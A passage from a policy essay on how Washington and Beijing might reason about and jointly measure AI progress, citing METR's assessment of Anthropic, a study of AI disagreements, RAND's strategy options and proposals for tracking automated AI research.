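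Companies' reports have a similar problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that automated research by its models was very unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. It agreed with the conclusion but found that the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence for it, partly because the sample was too small. Beijing would have even less reason to rely on such a survey.

More convincing evidence is harder to share. Anthropic said it made the redactions in METR's later assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and Chinese laboratories are among those developers. Even full access might not produce agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

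Research on other AI disputes suggests that more data on current models would have a limited effect on the disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On whether AI threatens human survival, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, for example, argued that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage, a claim that no measurement of today's models can settle. Koçak and colleagues add that in an earlier project, experts from opposing sides worked together for months, but their views converged little. The podcast findings may also apply to governments, which have public positions to defend, as the guests do.

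China's habit of judging each new result "without the conclusion in mind", as Sheehan put it to Thompson, is a sensible guard against seeing AGI everywhere, as long as somebody also tracks what the results add up to. The doubter in the table goes from 5 percent to 59 percent after three findings. If it judged each finding separately, starting from 5 percent every time, it would never get above 14 percent.

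### Acting before anyone agrees

Some strategies don't require a government to decide which belief is right. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a RAND paper that recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States spends money now to keep its options open. The country would invest in AI safety, prepare society for disruption, learn to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, adapt its security agencies, and write emergency plans.

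RAND describes seven strategies that the United States might follow. They include dominating AI, developing superintelligence jointly with China, seeking a verified global halt, and stopping its own most advanced work while preventing or destroying foreign programs. The best choice depends on five uncertainties: whether a decisive lead is possible, how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with very advanced AI, whether states can agree on restraint, and whether one state can suppress another's program. Clark thinks the United States is now mostly pursuing another of the seven, acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety.

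Believers and doubters can often agree on preparations that take few resources. If an emergency plan takes 2 units of resources and would save 50 in a fast takeoff, it is worth having whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above 4 percent, so even the doubter, who puts that chance at 5 percent, should support it. But keeping every option open can alarm a rival. A system that locates China's AI chips could help to verify a treaty or to choose targets, and Beijing would not know which use Washington intended.

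Governments could also decide in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing any plan that assumes AGI is far off once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, models will complete half of all two-week tasks by about May 2027. A doubter that has planned its response to such a result would be less likely to improvise one in a panic.

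Sarma and colleagues also come closest to proposing measurements that rival powers could both trust. They want AI companies to track how much of their research is done by AI, using standard formats that would let them share the results if coordination became necessary. Companies may be reluctant to go first because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators, so Sarma and colleagues suggest voluntary commitments or agreements arranged by governments.

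A system for Washington and Beijing to measure AI progress would need more than a common format. Each side would want its own experts to help write the tests, and some way to check that the other had submitted its best internal model. The two governments could limit what they revealed by exchanging only scores. They would also have to agree beforehand which scores would count as evidence for a fast takeoff, since otherwise each could find a reason afterwards to say it had expected the result.
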